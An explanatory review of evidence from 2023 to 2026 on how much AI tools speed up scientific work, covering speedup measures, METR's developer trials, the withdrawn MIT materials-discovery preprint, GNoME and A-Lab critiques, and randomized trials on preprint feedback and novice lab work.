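# Evidence on How Much AI Tools Speed Up Working Scientists, 2023 to 2026

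## What "speeding up science" means and how it is measured

Scientists have used artificial intelligence for decades, mostly to find patterns in data. Since 2023, many have also used large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer questions, write and code, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some leaders of the companies that build LLMs expect research to speed up greatly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, guessed that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years. Claims like this, that decades of science will fit into a few years, are called "compressed progress" for short.

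Fifty years of progress in five, or a hundred in ten, means discoveries arrive about ten times as fast as usual. Amodei bases this estimate on a small number of major discoveries, roughly one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that more talent would produce many more of them, because the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly and because many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Most of these discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many could be pursued at once. He doubts that discoveries could arrive a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

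This argument draws on history and includes no measurements. It also relies on hindsight, because a biologist in 1990 had many bacterial oddities to choose from and no sign of which one would matter. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws constrain it more than Amodei believes.

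The period in Amodei's forecast begins only when what he calls powerful AI exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. In a 2026 follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that such a system might be one to two years away, or considerably further. Studies of the weaker tools that scientists have used since 2023 therefore cannot test his forecast, but they can show whether those tools changed the rate of discovery and which parts of research limited it.

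### Task speedup, output gain and discovery rate

People who say that AI speeds up science may mean any of three things. The task speedup is the time a research task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, at equal quality. The output gain is the rise in what a scientist produces in a year (papers, protein structures, patents), regardless of the work's value. The discovery rate is how many findings of a given importance a field establishes in a year. Amodei's factor of ten applies to this rate.

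A hypothetical postdoc wants to know whether a certain gene lengthens the lives of mice. She spends 12 hours of her 40-hour week writing code. An AI tool lets her code three times faster, so the same work now takes 4 hours, a task speedup of 3. She uses the eight hours saved to analyze old datasets and publishes three papers that year instead of two, an output gain of 50 percent. But her mice still live for two or three years, and she cannot tell whether the gene lengthens their lives until they die. If the extra paper does not answer an important question, the discovery rate has not changed.

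Output is easy to count, but it is an imperfect measure of discovery. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26 percent in a year, but warned against treating that number as a measure of discoveries. Its list of AI discoveries with experimental confirmation was still short. AI companies usually count code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, said this does not amount to eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

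The discovery rate is harder to measure, because someone has to judge importance and that can take years. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) puts the average time from finding a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years, so a drug based on a target that AI helped to find in 2024 would typically reach patients between 2034 and 2039. The same document repeats an estimate that doubling the transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The extra effort only maintained the rate of progress, and a large gain in output could likewise leave the discovery rate unchanged.

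### Calculating a task speedup

The formula is a ratio:

**task speedup = time without AI ÷ time with AI**, for results of equal quality.

A program that took six hours and now takes two has a speedup of 3. Studies often report percentages, which need converting. Taking 50 percent less time is a speedup of 2, and taking 19 percent more time is a speedup of 0.84, which is a slowdown.

Equal quality is the condition that studies most easily neglect. Solomon Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use AI for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the careless analyst has a speedup of 15 and the careful one 2.6, although the careless one has left the errors for somebody else to correct. Lijo wants studies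 to report the time saved alongside the extra errors that a blind audit finds in the finished work. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct. A typing mistake in a draft would take far less, but a wrong dose in an animal experiment might take more.

Many surveys record hours saved instead of ratios. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a set of proposed measures for AI companies, includes both the percentage speed-up on a task and the hours per week that AI saves on it. There are two ways to convert hours saved into a ratio. Suppose a scientist with a 40-hour week reports saving seven hours. She may mean that the work that used to fill her week now takes 33 hours, which gives a ratio of 40/33, or 1.21. Or she may mean that she still works 40 hours but gets through what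 would have taken her 47, which gives 47/40, or 1.18. The difference is small for seven hours saved, but for twenty the two ratios are 2 and 1.5.

| Hours saved in a 40-hour week | Old work now takes less time | More work now fits into 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40/38 = 1.05 | 42/40 = 1.05 |
| 7 | 40/33 = 1.21 | 47/40 = 1.18 |
| 10 | 40/30 = 1.33 | 50/40 = 1.25 |
| 20 | 40/20 = 2.00 | 60/40 = 1.50 |

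The two readings also count different tasks, because people who get an AI tool start doing things they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR (2026) separated the speedup on old tasks (how much faster last year's to-do list could be done with AI) from the speedup on new tasks (how much longer this year's list would take without it). Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of a person's work lies between the two, and the speedup on old tasks is the lower figure. Each row of the table fixes the number of hours, which is why the table seems to show the reverse. If AI cuts a scientist's old week from 40 hours to 33, the same pace over a full 40-hour week of new tasks would save about eight and a half hours, not seven.

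Gains in speed can be much larger than gains in value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data, which is now quick to make but of little use to the project.

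In a third exercise, METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff working with a coding tool. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken by hand, which gave speedups between 1.5 and 13. METR treats these as a soft upper bound because the transcripts leave out work done without AI, they include tasks nobody would have done by hand, and the LLM's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's. Work that AI doesn't speed up also lowers the overall figure. Someone who codes for four hours at 4 times the speed and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5.

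### Kinds of evidence

Every study of this subject has to estimate something that nobody can observe, namely how the same work would have gone without AI.

A randomized trial is the best way to isolate the effect of an AI tool. Chance decides who gets the tool, or which tasks a person may use it on, so the two groups differ only in access to AI, apart from luck. But the result is an average, which can hide large differences between people or tasks. Lijo reanalysed a METR trial in which AI slowed software developers down on average, and found that the data from its 246 tasks are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of them. Results also depend on the setting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, productivity gains are usually 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most experiments at real workplaces. A trial that lasts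 hours or weeks is also too short to measure a change in the discovery rate.

In a natural experiment, an outside event takes the place of random assignment. For example, one institute's licence for an AI tool might start a year before its neighbour's, for reasons unrelated to either institute's research. Researchers can then follow both institutes for years and count papers or structures, which few trials can do. The comparison is valid only if output at the two institutes would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Data from earlier years can make that assumption plausible but cannot prove it.

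Before-and-after comparisons of adopters are much more common. They compare the output of scientists who took up AI with their own earlier output, or with that of colleagues who did not. Publication databases make such studies easy to run on very large samples. Their weakness is selection bias, the error that arises when people who choose to use AI already differ from those who do not. If AI had no effect, but ambitious scientists with growing laboratories adopted it first, their output would still pull ahead after adoption, and the gain from laboratory growth would be mistaken for an effect of AI. Comparing each scientist with her own past removes lasting differences such as talent, but not the effect of a new grant or two new students arriving in the year she adopts AI. A bigger sample does not remove that bias either.

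Selection bias can also affect a randomized trial and make the speedup from AI look smaller than it is. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with software developers, who had to agree not to use AI on a randomly chosen share of their tasks. METR (2026) reported that more and more developers declined to take part, and that 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. The trial therefore lost the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR considers its estimate of the speedup a likely lower bound.

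Surveys reach many fields quickly and can cover questions no trial could, such as whether AI changed what a scientist chose to work on. But they record beliefs, which can be inaccurate. In METR's first trial, the developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found the same tendency on simple tasks. Participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, mainly because working with the AI took twice as long as they had predicted. It is unclear how far this applies to a week of laboratory work, since the fixed time needed to type a request matters most on trivial tasks. Surveys can also draw unrepresentative samples. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed for its survey of technical workers replied, and enthusiasts may well have been overrepresented among them.

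Case reports, in which scientists describe how AI helped with a particular problem, are the weakest evidence on speed. A good case report can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens, because scientists rarely write up the times when AI didn't help. A collection that OpenAI published in 2025 about its model GPT-5 includes a case in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers got, in seconds, complete proofs that would have taken him an hour or more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI report suggests GPT‑5 is starting to ease scientists' daily workloads*, humans had set the problem, chosen the strategy and judged the results in almost every case in the collection.

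### The tools and why a study's date matters

The simplest tool is the LLM chatbot, which answers typed questions. OpenAI counted nearly 1.3 million people a week discussing advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT in January 2026. They mostly used it to write code, analyse data, work through mathematics or review literature. An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search or code. Coding agents like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex open a researcher's files, write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again.

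A specialised model does one scientific task. AlphaFold 3, for instance, predicts the shape that proteins form together with DNA, RNA or small molecules. Laboratories increasingly use an LLM to plan the work and a specialised model to make the predictions. An AI co-scientist is a system of several agents that proposes hypotheses, ranks them and plans or analyses experiments. Google's AI co-scientist is the best-known example.

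Scientists who said in 2023 that they used AI usually meant a chatbot. That year's leading model, GPT-4, scored 39 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions on which experts reach 65 percent. OpenAI reports a score of 93.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro, a late-2025 model, but on a subset of the test called Diamond, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. The change in the length of tasks that models can handle is more informative about research. METR measures length as the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay that since 2024 AI systems had become able to do tasks of several hours, and he cited METR's figure of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear right answer, and the models in use by autumn 2026 are newer than Opus 4.5.

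The measured effect of AI changed within months in METR's two trials with developers. In the first, which used tools from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. When some of the same developers returned for the trial that began in August, their tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI. The range of uncertainty ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more, and the missing tasks make even that range doubtful. Trials can produce results within months, but studies of publications need several years of data, and studies of the discovery rate need more. The studies that come closest to testing Amodei's claim therefore tend to describe the oldest tools.

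## Materials discovery and the withdrawn productivity study

A study released in late 2024, which its author's university disavowed in May 2025, had seemed to avoid this problem. It appeared to combine the random assignment of a trial with four years of records from an industrial laboratory, long enough to follow new materials into patents and products. Prominent economists praised it and official reports cited it before the university disavowed it.

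### What the preprint claimed

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large, unnamed US firm that had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. Its author, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A scientist entered the properties she wanted, such as how strongly a material should bend light, and the tool returned recipes for compounds that should have them. She then chose which compounds to make and test. The tool, a specialised model, represented each material as a network of atoms and bonds. The firm had supposedly trained it on known structures, then on the properties needed for each application, and finally on the results of its own experiments.

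By this account, the firm randomly assigned 221 research teams to three waves, which received the tool about six months apart, starting in May 2022. Teams still waiting served as the comparison group. A material counted as discovered once the laboratory entered it in an internal database of compounds fit for use in products.

According to the preprint, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents, and built 17 percent more product prototypes containing the new compounds. Allowing for costs, the firm's research became 13 to 15 percent more efficient. The top tenth of scientists raised their output by 81 percent, while the bottom third gained almost nothing. Toner-Rodgers attributed the gap to differences in judgment. The tool had automated 57 percent of the work of thinking up compounds, which left scientists to assess its suggestions. The best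 scientists picked out the promising ones, while others spent their time testing compounds that failed. In a survey that 447 of the scientists supposedly answered, 82 percent said they were less satisfied with their work, mostly because it had become less creative and made less use of their skills.

Economists had good reasons to find this design convincing. Random assignment ruled out selection bias, and sound randomized trials of AI in research have usually covered short tasks, not years of work. The preprint also addressed the objection that AI might raise the count of new materials by producing many worthless ones. It reported that the new compounds came closer to their target properties and differed more from known materials, and that the patents introduced more new technical terms. It also checked whether teams with the tool had simply beaten other teams to the same discoveries.

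The results were also surprising, because earlier experiments with LLMs on writing and customer service had mostly found that weaker workers gained most. The gains shrank from materials to patents to prototypes, as expected if later stages of development were a bottleneck. Dugan and Lahart noted in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025, that the findings ran against the views of the student's two best-known mentors. David Autor hoped that AI would narrow income gaps, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, doubted that it would do much for productivity. Acemoglu nevertheless called the work "fantastic", and Autor said he was "floored".

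### How the study fell apart

Toner-Rodgers first presented the work at an MIT lunch seminar in June 2024. In November he presented it at the National Bureau of Economic Research, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. Around the end of the year the preprint reached Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. According to Dugan and Lahart, Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date. He also knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed his doubts to Acemoglu and Autor, who began to investigate.

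On 31 January Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. The holder of that address could have sent emails that appeared to come from Corning. Dugan and Lahart reported that the agency found Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address. He never answered the complaint, and Corning won the address.

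In early February, MIT's Committee on Discipline opened a confidential review. Toner-Rodgers kept promoting the paper and presented it on 5 March at an online Materials Research Society workshop.

MIT announced its conclusion on 16 May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record*, which includes a letter to arXiv, the website that hosted the preprint. In the letter, MIT wrote that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and "no confidence in the veracity of the research contained in the paper". Normally only an author can withdraw a paper from arXiv, and Toner-Rodgers had not done so although MIT had told him to. MIT therefore asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, and arXiv did. MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic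 or public discussion. According to the statement, Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT.

Student privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing the outcome of its review, so what happened has not been publicly established. Dugan and Lahart wrote that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study. That May, he told fellow students in a WhatsApp message that he had real data from a materials company and had faked the data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M both told the newspaper that they had not run such an experiment or shared data with him.

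### The warning signs

On the day of MIT's statement, the materials scientist Ben Shindel published a long list of reasons to doubt the preprint. He admitted that he had not opened it when it first made the news, because its main result sounded reasonable.

The first reason to doubt the study was the firm it described. Shindel (2025), in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, could think of only four companies that might employ more than a thousand people on materials discovery alone: 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning. None fitted well, because the preprint divided its scientists fairly evenly between biomaterials, ceramics and glasses, metals, and polymers, and few companies do that much research in all four. He also asked why a company would run a large randomized trial on its own staff, track them for years, and then give everything to a student just starting his doctorate. A company might reasonably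 want to stay anonymous, and economists do sometimes get data from firms through personal contacts. But any reader could have asked these questions in November 2024, and the answers would have been easy to check if MIT had required its students to show where their data came from.

Shindel also objected to how the preprint compared materials. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have measured novelty by comparing the atomic structure of each new crystal with those of more than 150,000 known ones. Shindel doubted that an economics student could have carried out this difficult calculation alone, and the preprint described no special help with it. He also did not see how one scale of similarity could cover such different classes of material. He thought the resulting graph looked suspiciously like one from a study of drug molecules that the preprint cited. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College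 London, had already questioned the measure of novelty when the preprint came out.

The preprint restricted this comparison to crystals, which partly answers the objection but creates another problem. It reported that 64 percent of all materials were crystals, but only about half of the scientists worked on metals, ceramics or glasses, and glasses are not crystals. The rest worked on polymers and biomaterials, few of which have the regular atomic structure that the method requires.

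The measure of quality was also doubtful. Toner-Rodgers scored each material by how closely its measured properties matched its designers' targets. According to Shindel, industrial laboratories care at least as much about durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which can rarely be expressed as a single number. Yet Toner-Rodgers reported improvement on all six measures of quality.

Shindel found the results too neat. Materials, patents, prototypes, quality and novelty all rose, the scientists' opinions of their own skills matched the estimates, and a round of layoffs fell mostly on people with poor judgment. Real trials on such a complicated subject usually give some unclear answers. Neat results are a reason to look more closely, but they prove nothing by themselves, because a large effect in a large sample can produce many clear results.

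The tool was hard to believe for its date, because the firm had supposedly begun a large-scale rollout in May 2022, a year and a half before Google DeepMind published its best-known work on predicting crystals. Palgrave pointed out that the usual methods of calculating a material's properties from its atoms work best for simple crystals and are of little use for glasses or biomaterials, yet the preprint credited one set of models with helping scientists in all these fields. A company can be ahead of published research, but specialists could have raised this objection as soon as the preprint appeared, while economists were poorly placed to do so.

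Readers could find the errors in the preprint's tables without knowing anything about materials. One table, meant to show that random assignment had produced similar groups, lists the share of scientists who worked on metals as 34 percent in each of the first two waves and 20 percent in the third. The usual formula divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread within them, which gives about 0.3 here, but the table reports 0.04. Another table marks an estimate of 0.0014, with a standard error of 0.008, as statistically significant at the 5 percent level. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at that level, and this one is less than a fifth of it. Even if the figure is a misprint for 0.014, it is still too small.

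A third table conflicts with the main result. It estimates how the benefit of AI varied with a scientist's skill, on scales where zero is average skill. Under the interpretation given in the preprint, the table implies a gain of about 0.2 percent for a scientist of average skill, with a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. The average gain across all scientists should then be about the same, but the headline figure was 44 percent.

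Even with genuine data, the study's design would have left the estimate for prototypes dependent on assumptions that randomization could not guarantee. The last teams received the tool about a year after the first, and the rise in prototypes appeared more than a year after adoption. By then every team had the tool, so the early teams could be compared only with teams that had used it for a shorter time.

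Other evidence was in drafts that were not public. Dugan and Lahart obtained one from April 2024 that described 421 teams and one from September that described 221. The share of idea generation done by AI also fell between the drafts, from "more than three-quarters" to 57 percent. Authors often correct such figures, but a change of 200 teams in a finished experiment needs an explanation, and only people who had seen both drafts could have asked for one.

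Peer review might not have caught the problem. According to Toner-Rodgers's website, the journal had invited him to revise and resubmit the paper, so the editors had not rejected it after a first round of review. Shindel believes the paper would have been published if it had attracted less attention.

### How far the result spread

The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams* presented the findings in December 2024 as the results of a large controlled study. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Atlantic* and *Nature* also covered them. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official publications that referred to the preprint, one from the Congressional Research Service dated 27 March 2025 and one from the European Central Bank dated 1 April. Both appeared after MIT had begun its review, but the review was confidential, so neither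 institution could have known about it.

The number of academic citations is less certain. The economics index RePEc lists only two papers citing Toner-Rodgers, one about jobs and one about energy, but its automatic count misses many citations. Acemoglu and Autor said the preprint was already discussed extensively in research on AI and science, and that they spoke out because it was influencing projections.

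The study is evidence neither for nor against a speedup. If nobody ran the experiment, its results are unknown, including whether AI helps the best scientists most and makes research less enjoyable, as the preprint claimed. Some of these claims may be correct, but the preprint is no reason to be more confident of them.

### GNoME and the meaning of a new material

Apart from the withdrawn study, the evidence from materials science has mostly concerned whether AI can find new materials at all. In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a specialised model, GNoME, had helped identify 2.2 million crystal structures. About 380,000 were stable enough to be good candidates for the laboratory. About 48,000 stable crystals had been known before.

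GNoME worked in rounds. One program proposed candidates, often by swapping elements in known crystals, and the model predicted the energy of each. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics then checked the most promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round. A crystal counted as stable if breaking up into other known compounds would not lower its energy. By the end, more than 80 percent of the structures selected using the model passed this check, up from less than 6 percent at the start.

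This was a large gain in one early stage of the work. But a compound that passes the check may still be impossible to make, may break down at the temperature where people want to use it, or may have no use. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, according to the paper. That supports the accuracy of the predictions, although those researchers had not needed GNoME to make the structures.

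Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility and utility". Toner-Rodgers quoted this finding in a footnote. Many entries were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that make them useless in practice. Cheetham and Seshadri still considered the underlying method sound. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and replied that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials.

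Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a new material. If a chemist replaces one element in a known crystal with a similar one, the result counts as a new compound in a database, but another chemist may not think it merits a paper. GNoME expanded the list of stable candidates about eightfold, but the discovery rate depends on how many of them turn out to matter, and chemists have to make and test them to find out. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to do this kind of work.

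### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A paper published alongside GNoME's seemed to show that robots could also take over making new materials. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley, California, had built A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic powders. They reported that it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous operation.

The team chose target materials that calculations predicted to be stable and that it believed nobody had made. A model trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and X-rayed the product. Software compared the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target and estimated how much of the sample was the target material. If it was less than half, another program used the failed attempt to suggest a better recipe.

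A-Lab's weak point was identifying what it had made. Researchers can infer what an automated protein laboratory has made from the DNA they put in, but in a materials laboratory they have to analyse what comes out of the furnace. In a 2024 critique, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues went through the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Chemistry World reported their conclusion in *New analysis raises doubts over autonomous lab's materials*, noting problems with both the experiments and the calculations.

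In some cases the critics thought the software had matched the X-ray patterns badly and named the wrong compound. A more general problem was disorder. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two similar metals occupy separate, regularly repeating positions, but in a hot furnace the metals may mix at random across those positions. The mixed version may have been known for decades, and its X-ray pattern can look much like that of the predicted crystal, lacking only a few faint peaks. Software that does not account for the mixed version will report a new compound. Leeman and his co-authors judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this kind.

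Ceder accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but said the paper's purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, since A-Lab did carry out a long series of syntheses with little human help. It doesn't support the claim that A-Lab made 41 new materials. Even the original figures could not have shown a task speedup, because the team did not time human chemists working on the same targets.

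### Automated laboratories since 2025

More recent projects have mostly avoided this difficulty by searching for a property that instruments can measure directly. In July 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system for making quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. Earlier automated laboratories mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish and then took one measurement. The new system continuously changes and measures the mixture as it flows through a thin channel. The group reported collecting at least ten times as much data in the same time, with less chemical waste. They compared the system with other automated equipment, so the result measures an improvement in robotics and does not show how much faster the system is than a chemist. The extra data also helps only if it is needed for the search.

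CRESt, an MIT system that Ju Li and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, came closer to a useful discovery. It combines LLMs, which draw on published papers and discuss the plan with researchers, with robots that make and test catalysts. Over three months it explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best result was an eight-element catalyst for a fuel cell that runs on formate salt. It delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar of catalyst metal as pure palladium did.

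This result is harder to dispute than A-Lab's, because the catalyst worked in a fuel cell and its value does not depend on whether its crystal structure is new. But the factor of 9.3 measures the catalyst rather than the speed of the research, and much of it comes from using less of an expensive metal. Human researchers also helped correct problems in the experiments, and no comparison team searched for a catalyst without the system over the same three months.

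## Randomized trials of AI help with research tasks

Materials scientists have rarely timed a team without AI on the same problem as a team with it. In other fields, a few groups have run randomized trials of AI help with research tasks. The completed trials cover small parts of research, and in some the participants were not scientists.

### Feedback on 31,000 preprints

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which used papers from 150 fields that had first appeared on arXiv between January and June 2024. An LLM wrote feedback on about half of the papers, chosen at random. The scientists who had written those papers received an email with a link to a private page containing comments like a peer reviewer's, suggestions for a new title and a grammar check. The other scientists received no email.

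The emails went out in June and August 2024, one to five months after the papers appeared. Wang and colleagues excluded papers that had already been revised by then, leaving 31,020, and counted the revised versions posted over the following month. Papers in the comparison group averaged 0.039 revisions and papers with feedback averaged 0.044, a difference of 0.005, or 12.55 percent of the comparison group's rate.

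The percentage increase sounds much larger than the absolute difference because only one paper in 25 would have been revised in a given month anyway. The team sent feedback on more than 15,000 papers and got roughly 80 extra revisions, or about one for every 200 papers. The difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.9 percentage points.

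That average includes people who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. But the comparison group received no email, and some scientists may have revised a paper simply because a message reminded them of it. Wang and colleagues think this cannot explain the whole effect, because the extra revisions seemed to concern content more than wording, and scientists who got feedback used LLMs slightly more in later papers. Among those who had hardly used LLMs before, a detection program attributed 15.0 percent of the text in later abstracts to LLMs, against 14.2 percent in the comparison group. Neither point is strong, since the difference in content was only a tendency, and an email about an AI tool might make people curious about such tools regardless of how good the comments were.

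Wang and colleagues detected the effect only among less established scientists and those outside the English-speaking world. Revisions rose by 19.9 percent for papers with no contacted author in a country where English is an official language. They rose by about as much for scientists early in their careers and for those with few well-cited papers, and by 26.4 percent for papers with short reference lists. The researchers suggest that AI feedback helps most where scientists have few colleagues to read their drafts. This is plausible, but a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, because each estimate has its own margin of error. The evidence for a difference is stronger for language than for the other characteristics, since the estimate for English-speaking countries was very close to zero.

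A revision is also weak evidence that a paper improved. It may correct a serious mistake or only add a missing reference, and nobody judged whether the revised papers were better. Someone who used the comments only in the version sent to a journal would count as having made no revision. The trial didn't measure time either. Revising a paper takes work, so in the first month the feedback probably took up more of the scientists' time than it saved. The participants were as close to working scientists as possible, but the result does not show that they did tasks faster or produced more.

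### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether LLMs help with hands-on laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory. The team, at the research organisation Active Site, mainly wanted to know whether LLMs could help untrained people acquire skills that might be misused, but the trial is also one of the few sources of evidence on AI and hands-on science.

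Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. Their five tasks ranged from measuring out liquids accurately to growing cells and assembling DNA. The organisers described the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

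The main outcome was whether a participant completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four people with LLMs (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would succeed without LLMs and 40 percent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

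After seeing how few people finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task, the model estimated that a person with an LLM was 1.42 times as likely to succeed as a person without one, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This ratio compares success rates and doesn't measure how much faster people worked. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less confidence than a planned one. The estimate still makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025.

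With LLMs, 69 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the LLM group than in the other group. LLMs helped less with assembling DNA. The LLM group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and the group asked for the correct materials about as often as people without LLMs did. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette.

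These results are hard to apply to trained biologists, because expertise could increase or reduce the benefit. Hong and colleagues argue that experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they might gain more than novices. Biologists would probably have noticed some of the faulty DNA sequences before ordering anything. But they already know how to grow cells, the task where the LLMs helped most. Instructions for a routine procedure would save them a few minutes at best and wouldn't make the cells grow faster. The trial is most informative about scientists learning an unfamiliar technique without a colleague to teach them, though they would still start with far more background than the participants had.

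### Experienced software developers

The trials that measured time most carefully took place in software development. In the first METR trial, developers took longer when they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 participants worked on open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average and that typically had more than a million lines of code.

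Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers could not appear more productive by splitting work into more pieces or writing longer code. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When allowed to use AI, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

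The 19 percent slowdown has a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. This result is surprising because the developers did not have to use AI on the tasks where METR permitted it. If they had known when AI would slow them down, they could have avoided the delay by working without it.

The developers misjudged how AI affected their working time. Before the trial, they expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. The developers' error was specific to AI, since the tasks they expected to be long usually were.

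Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for answers and checking them. They also spent slightly more time doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some found working with AI less tiring, which could explain why it felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the developers had traded speed for ease.

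The developers reported their own working times, which is a weakness given how badly they judged the effect of AI. But recording how long a task took just after finishing it is easier than estimating how long it would have taken otherwise, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. The setting is a more serious limit, because the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an AI tool. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues thought people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI.

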